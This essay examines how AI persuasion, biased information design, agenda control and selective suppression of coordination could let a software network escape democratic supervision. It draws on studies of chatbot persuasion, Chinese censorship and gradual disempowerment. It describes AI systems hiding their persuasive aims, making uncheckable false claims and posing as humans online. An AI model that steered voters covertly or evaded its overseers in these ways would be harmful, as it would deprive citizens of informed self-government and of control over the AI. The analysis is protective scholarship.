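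People seem harder to move on candidates than on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. The conversation moved them 3.9 points towards her on a rating scale, which does not mean that 3.9 per cent of them changed their vote.

### Getting people to act

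An opinion affects a public decision only if somebody acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform or nuclear war. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

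The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero, though with so few data points the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that could mix facts with emotional appeals, requests for small commitments and talk of future regret increased it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

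### Information and manipulation

A citizen who weighs a true and relevant fact is using her own judgement, so persuading her with information is not in itself manipulation, even when a machine supplies it. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information. The systems' success is evidence that they influenced people, but it doesn't show that they bypassed anyone's judgement.

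Some findings are less reassuring. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had lied. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. In the petition experiments, the researchers instructed the models to hide that they were trying to persuade. Making false claims that a listener cannot check, or hiding the aim to persuade, is much closer to manipulation than supplying true facts quickly.

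A power trying to steer an election can manipulate voters or persuade them honestly. Votes won either way count the same, so the difference doesn't affect who wins, though it does affect what citizens have lost.

### From paid participants to an electorate

The researchers paid people to take part in these conversations and measured most of the effects immediately afterwards. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the earlier American study, the effect had already fallen from about 13 points to 5 after five weeks.

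Most voters would also have to be persuaded to chat with a bot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with theirs. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it sent more than one message. At that rate, an advertisement that reached 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 per cent of the adults reached.

The same study estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional advertising. That comparison is weak because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The experts' median estimate was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter.

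*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, argues that a message's reach usually matters more than its persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely ten times more persuasive than an average one.

Sceptics have good evidence from real campaigns. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. It also describes a study in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal results. Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty, social identity and material circumstances shape votes far more than the latest message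 does. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues predict that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes of opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They worry more about states that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that a campaign could steer a country by sending chatbots to find voters. It counts for less in the imagined country, where almost everyone already relies on an assistant. The steering power there would not have to buy attention, and it could renew its influence before it faded. Voters also know the main parties well and are often loyal to them, but few people have long-held views on questions such as who should supervise a software network.

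Nobody has tested what years of daily conversation with a biased assistant would do. The effects might accumulate, or people might learn to discount them.

### One vote in a hundred

A small effect on each person can be enough to reverse a vote. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose one million people vote in a referendum on the elected board. Each decides independently, and each has a 49.6 per cent chance of voting against the board, which is the result the steering power wants. The standard deviation of the share voting against is

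√(0.496 × 0.504 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points. The board could lose only through a chance variation eight times that size, so it is practically certain to win.

Now suppose the assistants raise each voter's chance of voting against the board by one percentage point, to 50.6 per cent. The expected vote against the board is now twelve standard deviations above half, so the board is practically certain to lose. About 10,000 people, or one voter in 100, vote differently because of the assistants.

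This partly explains how people could be free individually but powerless collectively. In the example, the steering decided the referendum, even though any citizen could truthfully say that it very probably made no difference to her vote.

More generally, suppose a steering power with no rival can move s per cent of all voters from the other side to its own. It loses only if more than 50 + s per cent would have voted against it without the steering. That threshold is 51 per cent if s is 1, and 60 per cent if s is 10. Majority rule remains in the constitution, but a measure the steering power dislikes now needs a larger majority of the unsteered vote, while one it favours can pass with less than half.

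The steering power may not have to change any opinions. Suppose 504,000 people favour the board, 496,000 oppose it, and 60 per cent of each group usually votes. If the assistants remind only the opponents about polling day and their turnout rises to 62 per cent, the board loses by about 5,000 votes. In the petition experiments, AI systems were best at getting existing supporters to act, which suggests that this kind of influence is realistic.

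Real voters do not decide independently. A scandal or a recession moves many of them at once, so nobody can predict a close referendum nearly as confidently as in the example. If these shared swings have a standard deviation of two points, the same one-point shift raises the chance of defeating the board from about 42 per cent to 62 per cent, which would help a campaign a great deal but would not give it control of the outcome.

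In the scenario, a century passes in which no public wish that the steering power opposes becomes policy. This requires much more than an advantage in one close vote. Suppose the country votes on the board every four years, 25 times in all. Without steering, support for the board would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points, and would vary independently from one vote to the next. The table gives the steering power's chances.

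| Shift the steering power can produce | Chance of defeating the board once | Chance of defeating it 25 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58 per cent | About 1 in a million |
| 3 points | 73 per cent | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 points | 98 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 15 points | 99.9 per cent | 97 per cent |

If chatbots kept 14 per cent of their experimental effect, as the median expert estimated for advertisements, the 20-point effect on immigration policy would shrink to roughly three points. A steering power with that much influence would win most votes but still lose the board within a few decades. To win every time, it would need close to the full experimental effect in each vote, or other methods as well.

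### When rival persuaders cancel out

These calculations assume that only one side is trying to influence voters. If one campaign moves five per cent of voters towards the board and another moves five per cent away from it, the result doesn't change. This may partly explain why field experiments in general elections find such small effects, since voters hear from both parties throughout. The participants in the AI experiments heard only one side, so those results don't show what would happen if a voter discussed the board with a skilled advocate of each position.

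A side that reaches many more people than its rival can gain votes overall even if both are equally persuasive. If each wins over a tenth of the people it talks to, but one talks to 80 per cent of voters and the other to 20 per cent, the first gains a net six percentage points. A side that depends on human volunteers may also be at a disadvantage against one that uses AI, even if its volunteers debate very well.

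On some questions there is no rival. The major parties in the imagined country may disagree about almost everything and still not want to quarrel with the network they use to reach voters. Supporters of the board would then have no well-funded party to speak for them.

Equal access to the technology would not fully solve the problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides in a contest use the most persuasive systems, the suppliers gain leverage because they can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. That benefit depends on a supplier willing to serve them.

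A single supplier could produce the selective pattern in the scenario. The network has no stake in pensions, so it serves every party equally well, their efforts roughly cancel out, and the public gets its way. On the question of the board, it can give one side fluent arguments and the other feeble ones. It needs only a rule about the few issues that affect it, not a separate plan for each issue.

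### Steering with accurate information

Voters might demand evidence to protect themselves, but someone has to decide which evidence to collect. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed the power to make that choice in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. She initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if, after seeing the evidence, she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but the judge knows how it works and he must report the result honestly. If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants.

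He can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation. It always incriminates a guilty defendant, and it incriminates an innocent one with a probability of three in seven. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them, along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

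He cannot raise the conviction rate any further. The judge convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, and her beliefs must average 30 per cent over all the defendants, so she can convict at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent, of them. The investigation does not make her verdicts more accurate. She would have been right in 70 cases out of 100 if she had acquitted everybody. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70.

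In the imagined country, citizens might think there is a 30 per cent chance that the network is safe to leave unsupervised, and agree to leave it unsupervised only if they think that chance is at least 50 per cent. Whoever runs the network could commission an audit that always passes a safe network and passes an unsafe one three times in seven. Citizens would then agree 60 per cent of the time, and the network would be unsafe in half of those cases.

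Nobody in either example lies, and the judge and the citizens reason perfectly from what they learn. This is not manipulation, because nothing bypasses their judgement. Even so, the person who chooses the test raises the chance of the outcome he wants from zero to 60 per cent. This depends on nobody else being able to choose a test. If an opposition party or a university could commission a more accurate audit, he would lose most of his advantage.

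In *Persuading Voters* (2016), Alonso and Câmara studied an electorate instead of a single judge. They found that under simple majority rule, a politician can design public information so that each possible finding persuades a different majority. This can leave most voters worse off than if the politician had no influence.

A simpler example than their model shows how. Suppose three regions of equal size vote on a data centre that the steering power wants. Each resident of the host region would lose 3 units through noise and water use, and each resident of the other two regions would gain 1 unit through cheaper services. A geological survey will determine the site, and all three regions are equally likely. Before the survey, each resident can expect to lose a third of a unit ((1 + 1 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1/3), so everybody votes against it.

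The steering power therefore pays for the survey and publishes the result before the vote. Two regions then know they will gain, and they outvote the third. The proposal passes wherever the survey shows the data centre would go. Every voter has used accurate information sensibly, but before the survey they all had reason to hope that nobody would publish the result.

A requirement for unanimity would prevent this, because the host region would always refuse. Alonso and Câmara likewise identify conditions under which most voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule. Such rules protect people against changes that a steering power wants, but they would make it harder for supporters of the elected board to win a change that the steering power opposes.

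### The order of votes

Agenda control is power over which options people vote on and in what order. It can decide the result even if no one's beliefs or wishes change. Suppose three voters, or three equal groups of voters, must choose between an elected board, a regulator made up of experts, and no supervision.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Board | Regulator | No supervision |
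| Ben | Regulator | No supervision | Board |
| Clara | No supervision | Board | Regulator |

Anna and Clara prefer the board to the regulator. Anna and Ben prefer the regulator to no supervision. Ben and Clara prefer no supervision to the board. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle. If the country holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order in which the options come up decides which one wins.

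| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator against no supervision | Regulator | Regulator against board | Board |
| Board against no supervision | No supervision | No supervision against regulator | Regulator |
| Board against regulator | Board | Board against no supervision | No supervision |

The option that enters last always wins. Someone who wants no supervision therefore only has to make the reasonable-sounding suggestion that the country first decide what kind of supervisor it would like, and then whether to have one.

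Voters who look ahead can upset this plan. Anna can see that the board would lose the second vote, so she may vote for the regulator in the first, and the regulator would go on to win. But even if all three voters look ahead, whoever sets the agenda can still get no supervision by holding the first vote between the regulator and no supervision. Ben prefers the regulator, but he knows it would then lose to the board, his last choice. So he votes for no supervision, which goes on to defeat the board.

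Cycles need a particular mixture of preferences. If three voters each ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be only 1 in 18. Cycles are much easier to find when proposals differ in more than one respect, such as how strict supervision should be and who should pay for it. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied such proposals as points in a space of two or more dimensions, where each voter prefers points closer to her own ideal. He proved that if every point loses to some other point in a majority vote, a person who controls the agenda can lead the voters from any point to any other through a series of majority votes. They can even end at a point that all of them like less than the starting point.

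The theorem requires the agenda-setter to know what the voters want and be able to keep making proposals. It also requires the voters to choose the option they prefer at each step without considering where the series is going. These conditions are hard to meet because real parliaments limit amendments and people get suspicious or tired. But a network that has advised nearly every citizen for years would know their preferences better than any human chairman ever has.

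Cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a single line and each voter prefers options closer to her own ideal. The favourite option of the median voter, who has half of the other voters on each side, then beats every alternative. The order of votes no longer matters, as long as her favourite is on the ballot.

Whoever decides what reaches the ballot can keep the option a majority would choose off it. Suppose supervision can range from 0 (none) to 10. The median voter wants 6, the present law is at 10, and those who run the network want 0. If they can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, they can propose 2.5. The median voter is 4 points from the present law and 3.5 from the proposal, so she accepts, as does everyone who wants less supervision than she does, which makes a majority. The law ends up at 2.5, although 6 would have beaten either option in a majority vote.

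Assistants could have a similar effect before any formal vote by influencing which proposals people take seriously, much as the biased writing assistants influenced what people wrote about. If the present law requires no supervision, those who run the network do not need to make an offer. They only have to keep the board off the ballot, and the law then stays the same however many people would have voted for the board.

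## How joint action can be blocked while individual speech stays free

If the people who run the network keep the elected board off the ballot, its supporters have to get it there themselves, through petitions, strikes, marches or a new party. All of these require many people to act at about the same time. People who want the same thing often fail to act together, even when nobody forbids it.

### Thresholds

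The American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained one reason in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined before that person will join. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join him because everyone else would need at least two others to go first.

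The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would still report a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. An observer who infers what people want from what they do will be badly wrong about at least one of the crowds.

The evenly spaced crowd is unusually fragile because every step depends on one person. But Granovetter also found sudden jumps in more realistic crowds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25, about six people join when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone joins when the standard deviation is slightly larger.

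In Granovetter's model, everyone can see how many others have joined, but the citizens of the imagined country learn this mostly from their assistants. Suppose that each person in the first crowd has a 99 per cent chance of hearing about any given participant. To join, the person with threshold 50 must hear about all 50 people before her, which has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Somebody is almost certain to miss a participant, and the growth stops there, more often than not at 12 people or fewer. A crowd with several people at each threshold would survive more omissions, but the network could also hide more than one participant in a hundred.

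### Hidden opinions

People also conceal what they want. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for standing out. That penalty shrinks as more people speak openly, so each person who pretends makes it harder for others to stop. An unpopular arrangement can therefore look popular for decades, then collapse within weeks once enough people stop pretending.

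Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said they had expected it but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

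Unlike East Germans, who had a secret police to fear, the imagined citizens fear only looking like cranks, but that can be enough to keep people from acting on a view they share. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Although 87 per cent privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, most of the men underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of these, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Since most of the men already approved of women working, the increase probably came from learning that their neighbours did too.

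### Common knowledge

Learning that others agree may still not be enough if the action needs many people. Suppose each assistant privately told its user that most citizens favour the board. Each citizen would know this without knowing whether anyone else had been told. They would lack common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, knows that others know it, and so on.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies produce common knowledge. People at a coronation or a rally receive a message and see that everyone else has received it too. Chwe pointed out that people at many gatherings face inwards in a circle, so each can see that the others are paying attention. He also noted that makers of products that people want more if others have them, such as computers, pay extra to advertise during the Super Bowl, which viewers know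 many others are watching.

Kurtulmuş's *Learning From The Enemies Of Freedom* explains censorship using a game from 1997, in which the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled resistance to a ruler. In the game, a ruler has violated the rights of two groups, A and B. The groups can remove him only if both challenge him, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do.

| | B challenges | B gives in |
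|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| A gives in | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both groups do best if they challenge together, but neither wants to do it alone. If A thinks B will challenge with probability p, challenging is worth 7p + (1 − p) to A, and giving in is worth 2. A should therefore challenge if p is above one in six. If the ruler punishes lone challengers so severely that their payoff falls from 1 to −28, A should challenge only if p is above six in seven.

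A ruler who gives up violence thus loses one way to stop people from acting together. A citizen who risks only ridicule may act on a slim hope that others will follow, so a soft dictatorship has to make people expect less support from one another than a brutal one does. Citizens' contentment makes this easier because they have less to gain from removing the ruler. If removal is worth only 2.5 to each group, and a lone challenger again gets 1, A needs p to be above two-thirds.

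The model leaves out free riders, who would welcome the board but hope others will do the work. Kurtulmuş accepts that free riding and conflicts of interest also prevent joint action. He claims only that people who overcome those problems still have to coordinate.

### What Chinese censors removed

The best evidence that a government can treat individual speech and joint action differently comes from China. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compares the theory that censors suppress criticism of the state with the theory that they suppress talk about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whatever position the writer takes.

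The researchers built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could act, and then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. They chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and collected about 3.7 million posts, from which they randomly selected 127,283 for closer analysis. On average, the censors removed about 13 per cent of posts. They seem to have reviewed most of them manually, and they usually acted within a day.

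The political sensitivity of a topic made less difference than the timing of the posts. The censors removed 24 per cent of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16 per cent on the least sensitive. The researchers also found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each, and compared the share of posts removed during the burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share rose during bursts by an average of 27 percentage points when the event involved protest, people who had organised protests before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news.

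King and colleagues then examined what the posts said. For Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in the city of Fuzhou, the censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether they supported the state or criticised it. For the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, they removed about 10 per cent of both kinds. They left up a post that accused a city government of shameless greed and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts on housing. They also removed many posts about a non-political rumour that salt protects people from radiation, which had sent crowds rushing to the shops.

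The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, both of which they always removed at a high rate. The second resembles the situation in the imagined country, where the public gets its way on parks and pensions but not on who supervises the network.

King and colleagues concluded that, with respect to speech about joint action, the Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". Their evidence for "individually free" is limited because they observed only what happened to posts after publication. They did not measure arrests, threats, keyword filters or self-censorship, and they thought the discussions they missed might be the ones that mattered most to the government.

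### Two further studies

Automatic filters had stopped some posts before the researchers could download them, which might have distorted the results. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 websites between April and July 2013. They randomly varied whether a post was about an event involving collective action, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference.

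The filters were widespread but crude. They held back 40 per cent of submissions, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, but they were poor at picking out posts about collective action. Human censors identified those posts. The researchers also set up their own Chinese website to learn how the software worked. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that customer service staff advised them to employ two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

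The Chinese government also adds posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts officials had written for the government, often while posing as ordinary citizens. About 80 per cent of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary martyrs. None of the posts in a random sample of 200 argued with the government's critics, although most journalists and scholars had believed that such writers did so.

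The posts came in bursts, often when the authorities had reason to fear protests. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported creating hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development. King and colleagues inferred that the aim was to change the subject. They could not tell whether the posts distracted anyone.

The estimate for all of China is 448 million such posts a year. It assumes that officials elsewhere write about as many posts per internet user as those in Zhanggong, so it depends heavily on data from a single district. About half of the posts would have appeared on government websites. The rest would make up one in every 178 posts on commercial sites, a small share that may still matter when hundreds appear together on a local forum.

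King and colleagues think the government tolerates common knowledge of grievances but tries to prevent common knowledge of collective action. In their view, people under an unelected government already know that others have grievances. Kurtulmuş considers the distinction between the two kinds of common knowledge too sharp. A citizen may know that everyone has heard about a corrupt mayor without knowing whether other people, who also benefit from the government, oppose it on balance. Hundreds of cheerful posts that seem to come from neighbours could mislead her about this.

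### Challenges and tighter control

Later researchers have qualified these results. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that the Chinese government sometimes asks the public to comment on policies. Censors may be much more tolerant of criticism the government has asked for than of unsolicited criticism. *Dilemma of criticism* accepts that the collective-action theory has considerable support but argues that it cannot explain every censorship decision.

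Gallagher and Miller (2021) found in *Who not what* that social media companies' decisions about which users to report to the government often depend more on who is posting than on what the post says. This fits the concern with collective action, because someone with a large following can bring people together. But it also means "individually free" may describe obscure people better than prominent ones.

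The posts in the three main studies all date from 2011 to 2014, and China has tightened its controls since then. In September 2013, its highest court ruled that the author of a defamatory online rumour could go to prison for up to three years if 500 people reposted it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in a private chat about a new virus, although he had not proposed any joint action. The studies establish the pattern well for the early 2010s, but it may no longer hold. For the scenario, it is enough that a government once ran such a system on a national scale.

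The system can also fail. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, which was under Covid lockdown, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper. Censors removed posts about the protests, but a blank sheet has no words for a filter to catch, and everyone in the street knew what it meant and knew that the others did too. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the state of the economy probably contributed to that decision.

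### Rulers who manage information

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators have moved from frightening people into obedience to persuading them that the government is competent. A spin dictator holds elections and tolerates some independent media. The main threat to him is a small informed group that can see his failures and tell everyone else. He buys off some of its members, discreetly censors others, and prosecutes opponents for fraud or tax evasion rather than dissent. Guriev and Treisman treat Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore from 1959 to 1990, as a pioneer of this method.

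Their evidence includes data on political killings, political prisoners and leaders' speeches. Among dictators who came to power in the 1970s, they classed about 60 per cent as ruling by fear and 13 per cent by spin. Among those who came to power in the 2000s, fewer than 10 per cent ruled by fear and just over half by spin. Violence declined, but a count of killings cannot show why people obey. They may obey a ruler who kills few people because they remember what his predecessors did.

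Several rulers have also gone back to fear. Russia under Vladimir Putin was one of the main examples of spin, but after invading Ukraine in 2022, his government introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and police detained many thousands of anti-war protesters. In Nicaragua, the authorities' response to protests in 2018 left more than 300 people dead. Venezuela's government arrested some 2,000 people after the disputed election of 2024. Guriev and Treisman allow for such reversals and argue that spin becomes harder to sustain when the economy does badly or the informed group grows too large to buy off.

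These cases count against the idea that rule by information is a stable final stage. The rulers had kept their police and prisons, and used them when persuasion failed. A soft dictatorship that lasts a century must either avoid such a failure or keep force in reserve. The imagined network has one advantage over a spin dictator, which is that it does not need people to believe it is competent. Citizens who think badly of it still cannot do anything about it if each believes that she is almost alone.

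### Free speech as a source of collective power

Philosophers usually defend free expression because it helps people find the truth or because individuals should decide for themselves what to believe. Kurtulmuş argues that rulers, employers and prison wardens fear it because people who can talk to one another can act together, which makes them harder to dominate. On his account, free expression matters because it lets many people build common knowledge and so gain a power that none of them has alone. Tocqueville had hoped for something similar from associations and the press.

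Kurtulmuş gives the example of an internal messaging app that Amazon planned for its staff. The words Amazon considered blocking included "union", "petition" and "pay raise". A worker who cannot type "union" to a colleague can still think what she likes about her pay, and may complain to her manager, but she will find it harder to learn who would join her.

His argument also explains why a right to speak is not enough. The Chinese authorities often avoid outright censorship because it tells people that there is something to hide. Instead, they slow access to a website or flood the public with more entertaining news. Anyone patient enough can still find the information, but cannot count on others having found it. In a democracy, people with money or political power can have a similar effect simply because many more people hear them. Kurtulmuş cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski,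 who argued that corporate messages often work without convincing anyone. If I merely suspect that an advertisement has convinced you, I can no longer rely on you to act with me.

A powerful speaker can also choose which option people coordinate on. Kurtulmuş describes two similar parties in a country where a party needs 7 per cent of the vote to enter parliament. Neither can reach that alone, and each party's supporters would rather see the other party in parliament than neither. If all the publicity goes to Party A, most of Party B's supporters will vote for A as well, even if they are the larger group, because they expect others to do so. The network could similarly let the board's supporters unite, but around an advisory committee with no powers.

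One weakness of the argument is that people can use collective power badly. Common knowledge also helps a crowd that wants to attack a minority, and Kurtulmuş notes that anti-Semitic propaganda can embolden existing anti-Semites without converting anybody. His account explains how free expression gives people power, but other principles have to determine what they may do with it. The account still identifies what the imagined citizens lack. Even if all their posts stay online, they may be unable to find out how many people agree with them.

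### What advanced manipulation adds

Kurtulmuş lists four conditions for a news report to become common knowledge in a society. The source must be reliable, people must know that it is, they must generally believe sources they know to be reliable, and they must know that others are paying attention to this source. Personalised information threatens the last condition. Newspaper readers know that thousands of others have seen the same front page, but a citizen whose AI assistant writes a separate bulletin for each user cannot know what anyone else has read, even if her own bulletin is entirely true.

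Nobody has yet measured this effect at the scale of a society. The closest experiments are on social media feeds. During the 2020 American election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. After three months, they found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. This is good evidence against strong claims that such feeds polarise people. But the study measured users' own attitudes, and coordination depends on what people believe about others. Facebook users in 2020 also still had television channels and newspapers in common.

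In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one actor answered correctly, the students' errors fell by about three quarters. This suggests that someone faking a consensus has a strong reason to hide even one person who agrees with the target, though Asch's students faced a group in the same room and had nothing at stake.

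A small organised group can also change what others do. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face, then added participants who insisted on a different name. When the added participants made up about a quarter of the group, the others usually switched. Fake accounts could do the same in an online community, although political convictions are harder to change than an arbitrary name.

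Language models make such accounts much cheaper to run, because a model can write original posts and answer replies. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum in late 2024 and early 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users did not know they were arguing with machines until the researchers told the moderators. The episode shows that machines can pass as human participants. It did not test whether they can fake a majority, because the accounts argued individually.

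Evidence from an actual campaign is less alarming. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Twitter users reached by Russian accounts before the 2016 American election. They found that 1 per cent of the users received 70 per cent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. People wrote those messages, and AI-written ones might have more effect. Like the Facebook experiment, the study did not test whether the messages gave people a false idea of what others believed.

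*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, describes how thousands of AI accounts with consistent personalities might join many communities, adapt to each and coordinate to give the impression that opinion was shifting. The component technologies exist, but their combined effect on a population is a projection. People might respond by distrusting everyone online. That would defeat the fake consensus, but it would help a steering power that only wants to keep people apart, because real supporters of the board would suspect one another of being machines.

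### Finding allies

The same technology could help people act together. In the petition experiments, it got existing supporters of a cause to sign. An assistant that knows its user's views could also introduce her to people who share them. Nobody has shown that this produces lasting political organisations.

Conditional pledges would be more powerful still. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person acted and 99 watched because nobody was willing to be the second to join. But if all 100 joined at once, each would have 99 companions, which is enough for everyone. Suppose each person privately tells a trusted intermediary how many others she needs, and the intermediary announces the action only after finding a group large enough for every member. All 100 then take part, without anyone changing her threshold or having to stand out alone.

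People already use simple versions of this. Crowdfunding websites collect money only if enough backers commit. Callisto, an American service for survivors of sexual assault, lets survivors confidentially record an attacker's name and puts them in touch when two name the same person. AI assistants could do this for far more complicated aims, for example by finding a version of the elected board that ten million people would support if the others did.

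Such a system has to identify what each person wants before anyone acts in public, so its operator would know about an opposition movement before the movement's own members did. The pledges would help the imagined citizens only if someone other than the network counted the pledges. Otherwise the network could keep reporting that there were slightly too few supporters.

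## How institutions can stop depending on what people want

Parliament's law on the elected board changed nothing because the agency in charge read it so narrowly. In most democracies, an agency that did this would be taking a risk, because voters could punish the minister, civil servants could resign or talk to the press, and unions could strike. Voters get their power from the constitution, but strikes and resignations are threats only because the state needs people's work. A state that could manage without people's labour, taxes and obedience would find it much easier to ignore them.

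### Explicit and implicit control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. Explicit control is deliberate, as in voting or boycotting a company. Implicit control happens without anyone intending it. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because other people need her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century.

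States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders to shoot.

Implicit control has never guaranteed decent government, since states that depended on their people have still committed genocide. But states that failed to meet basic human needs tended to collapse, and an automated state might not. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. For the same reason, nobody has been able to test what happens when it disappears.

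### What automation removes

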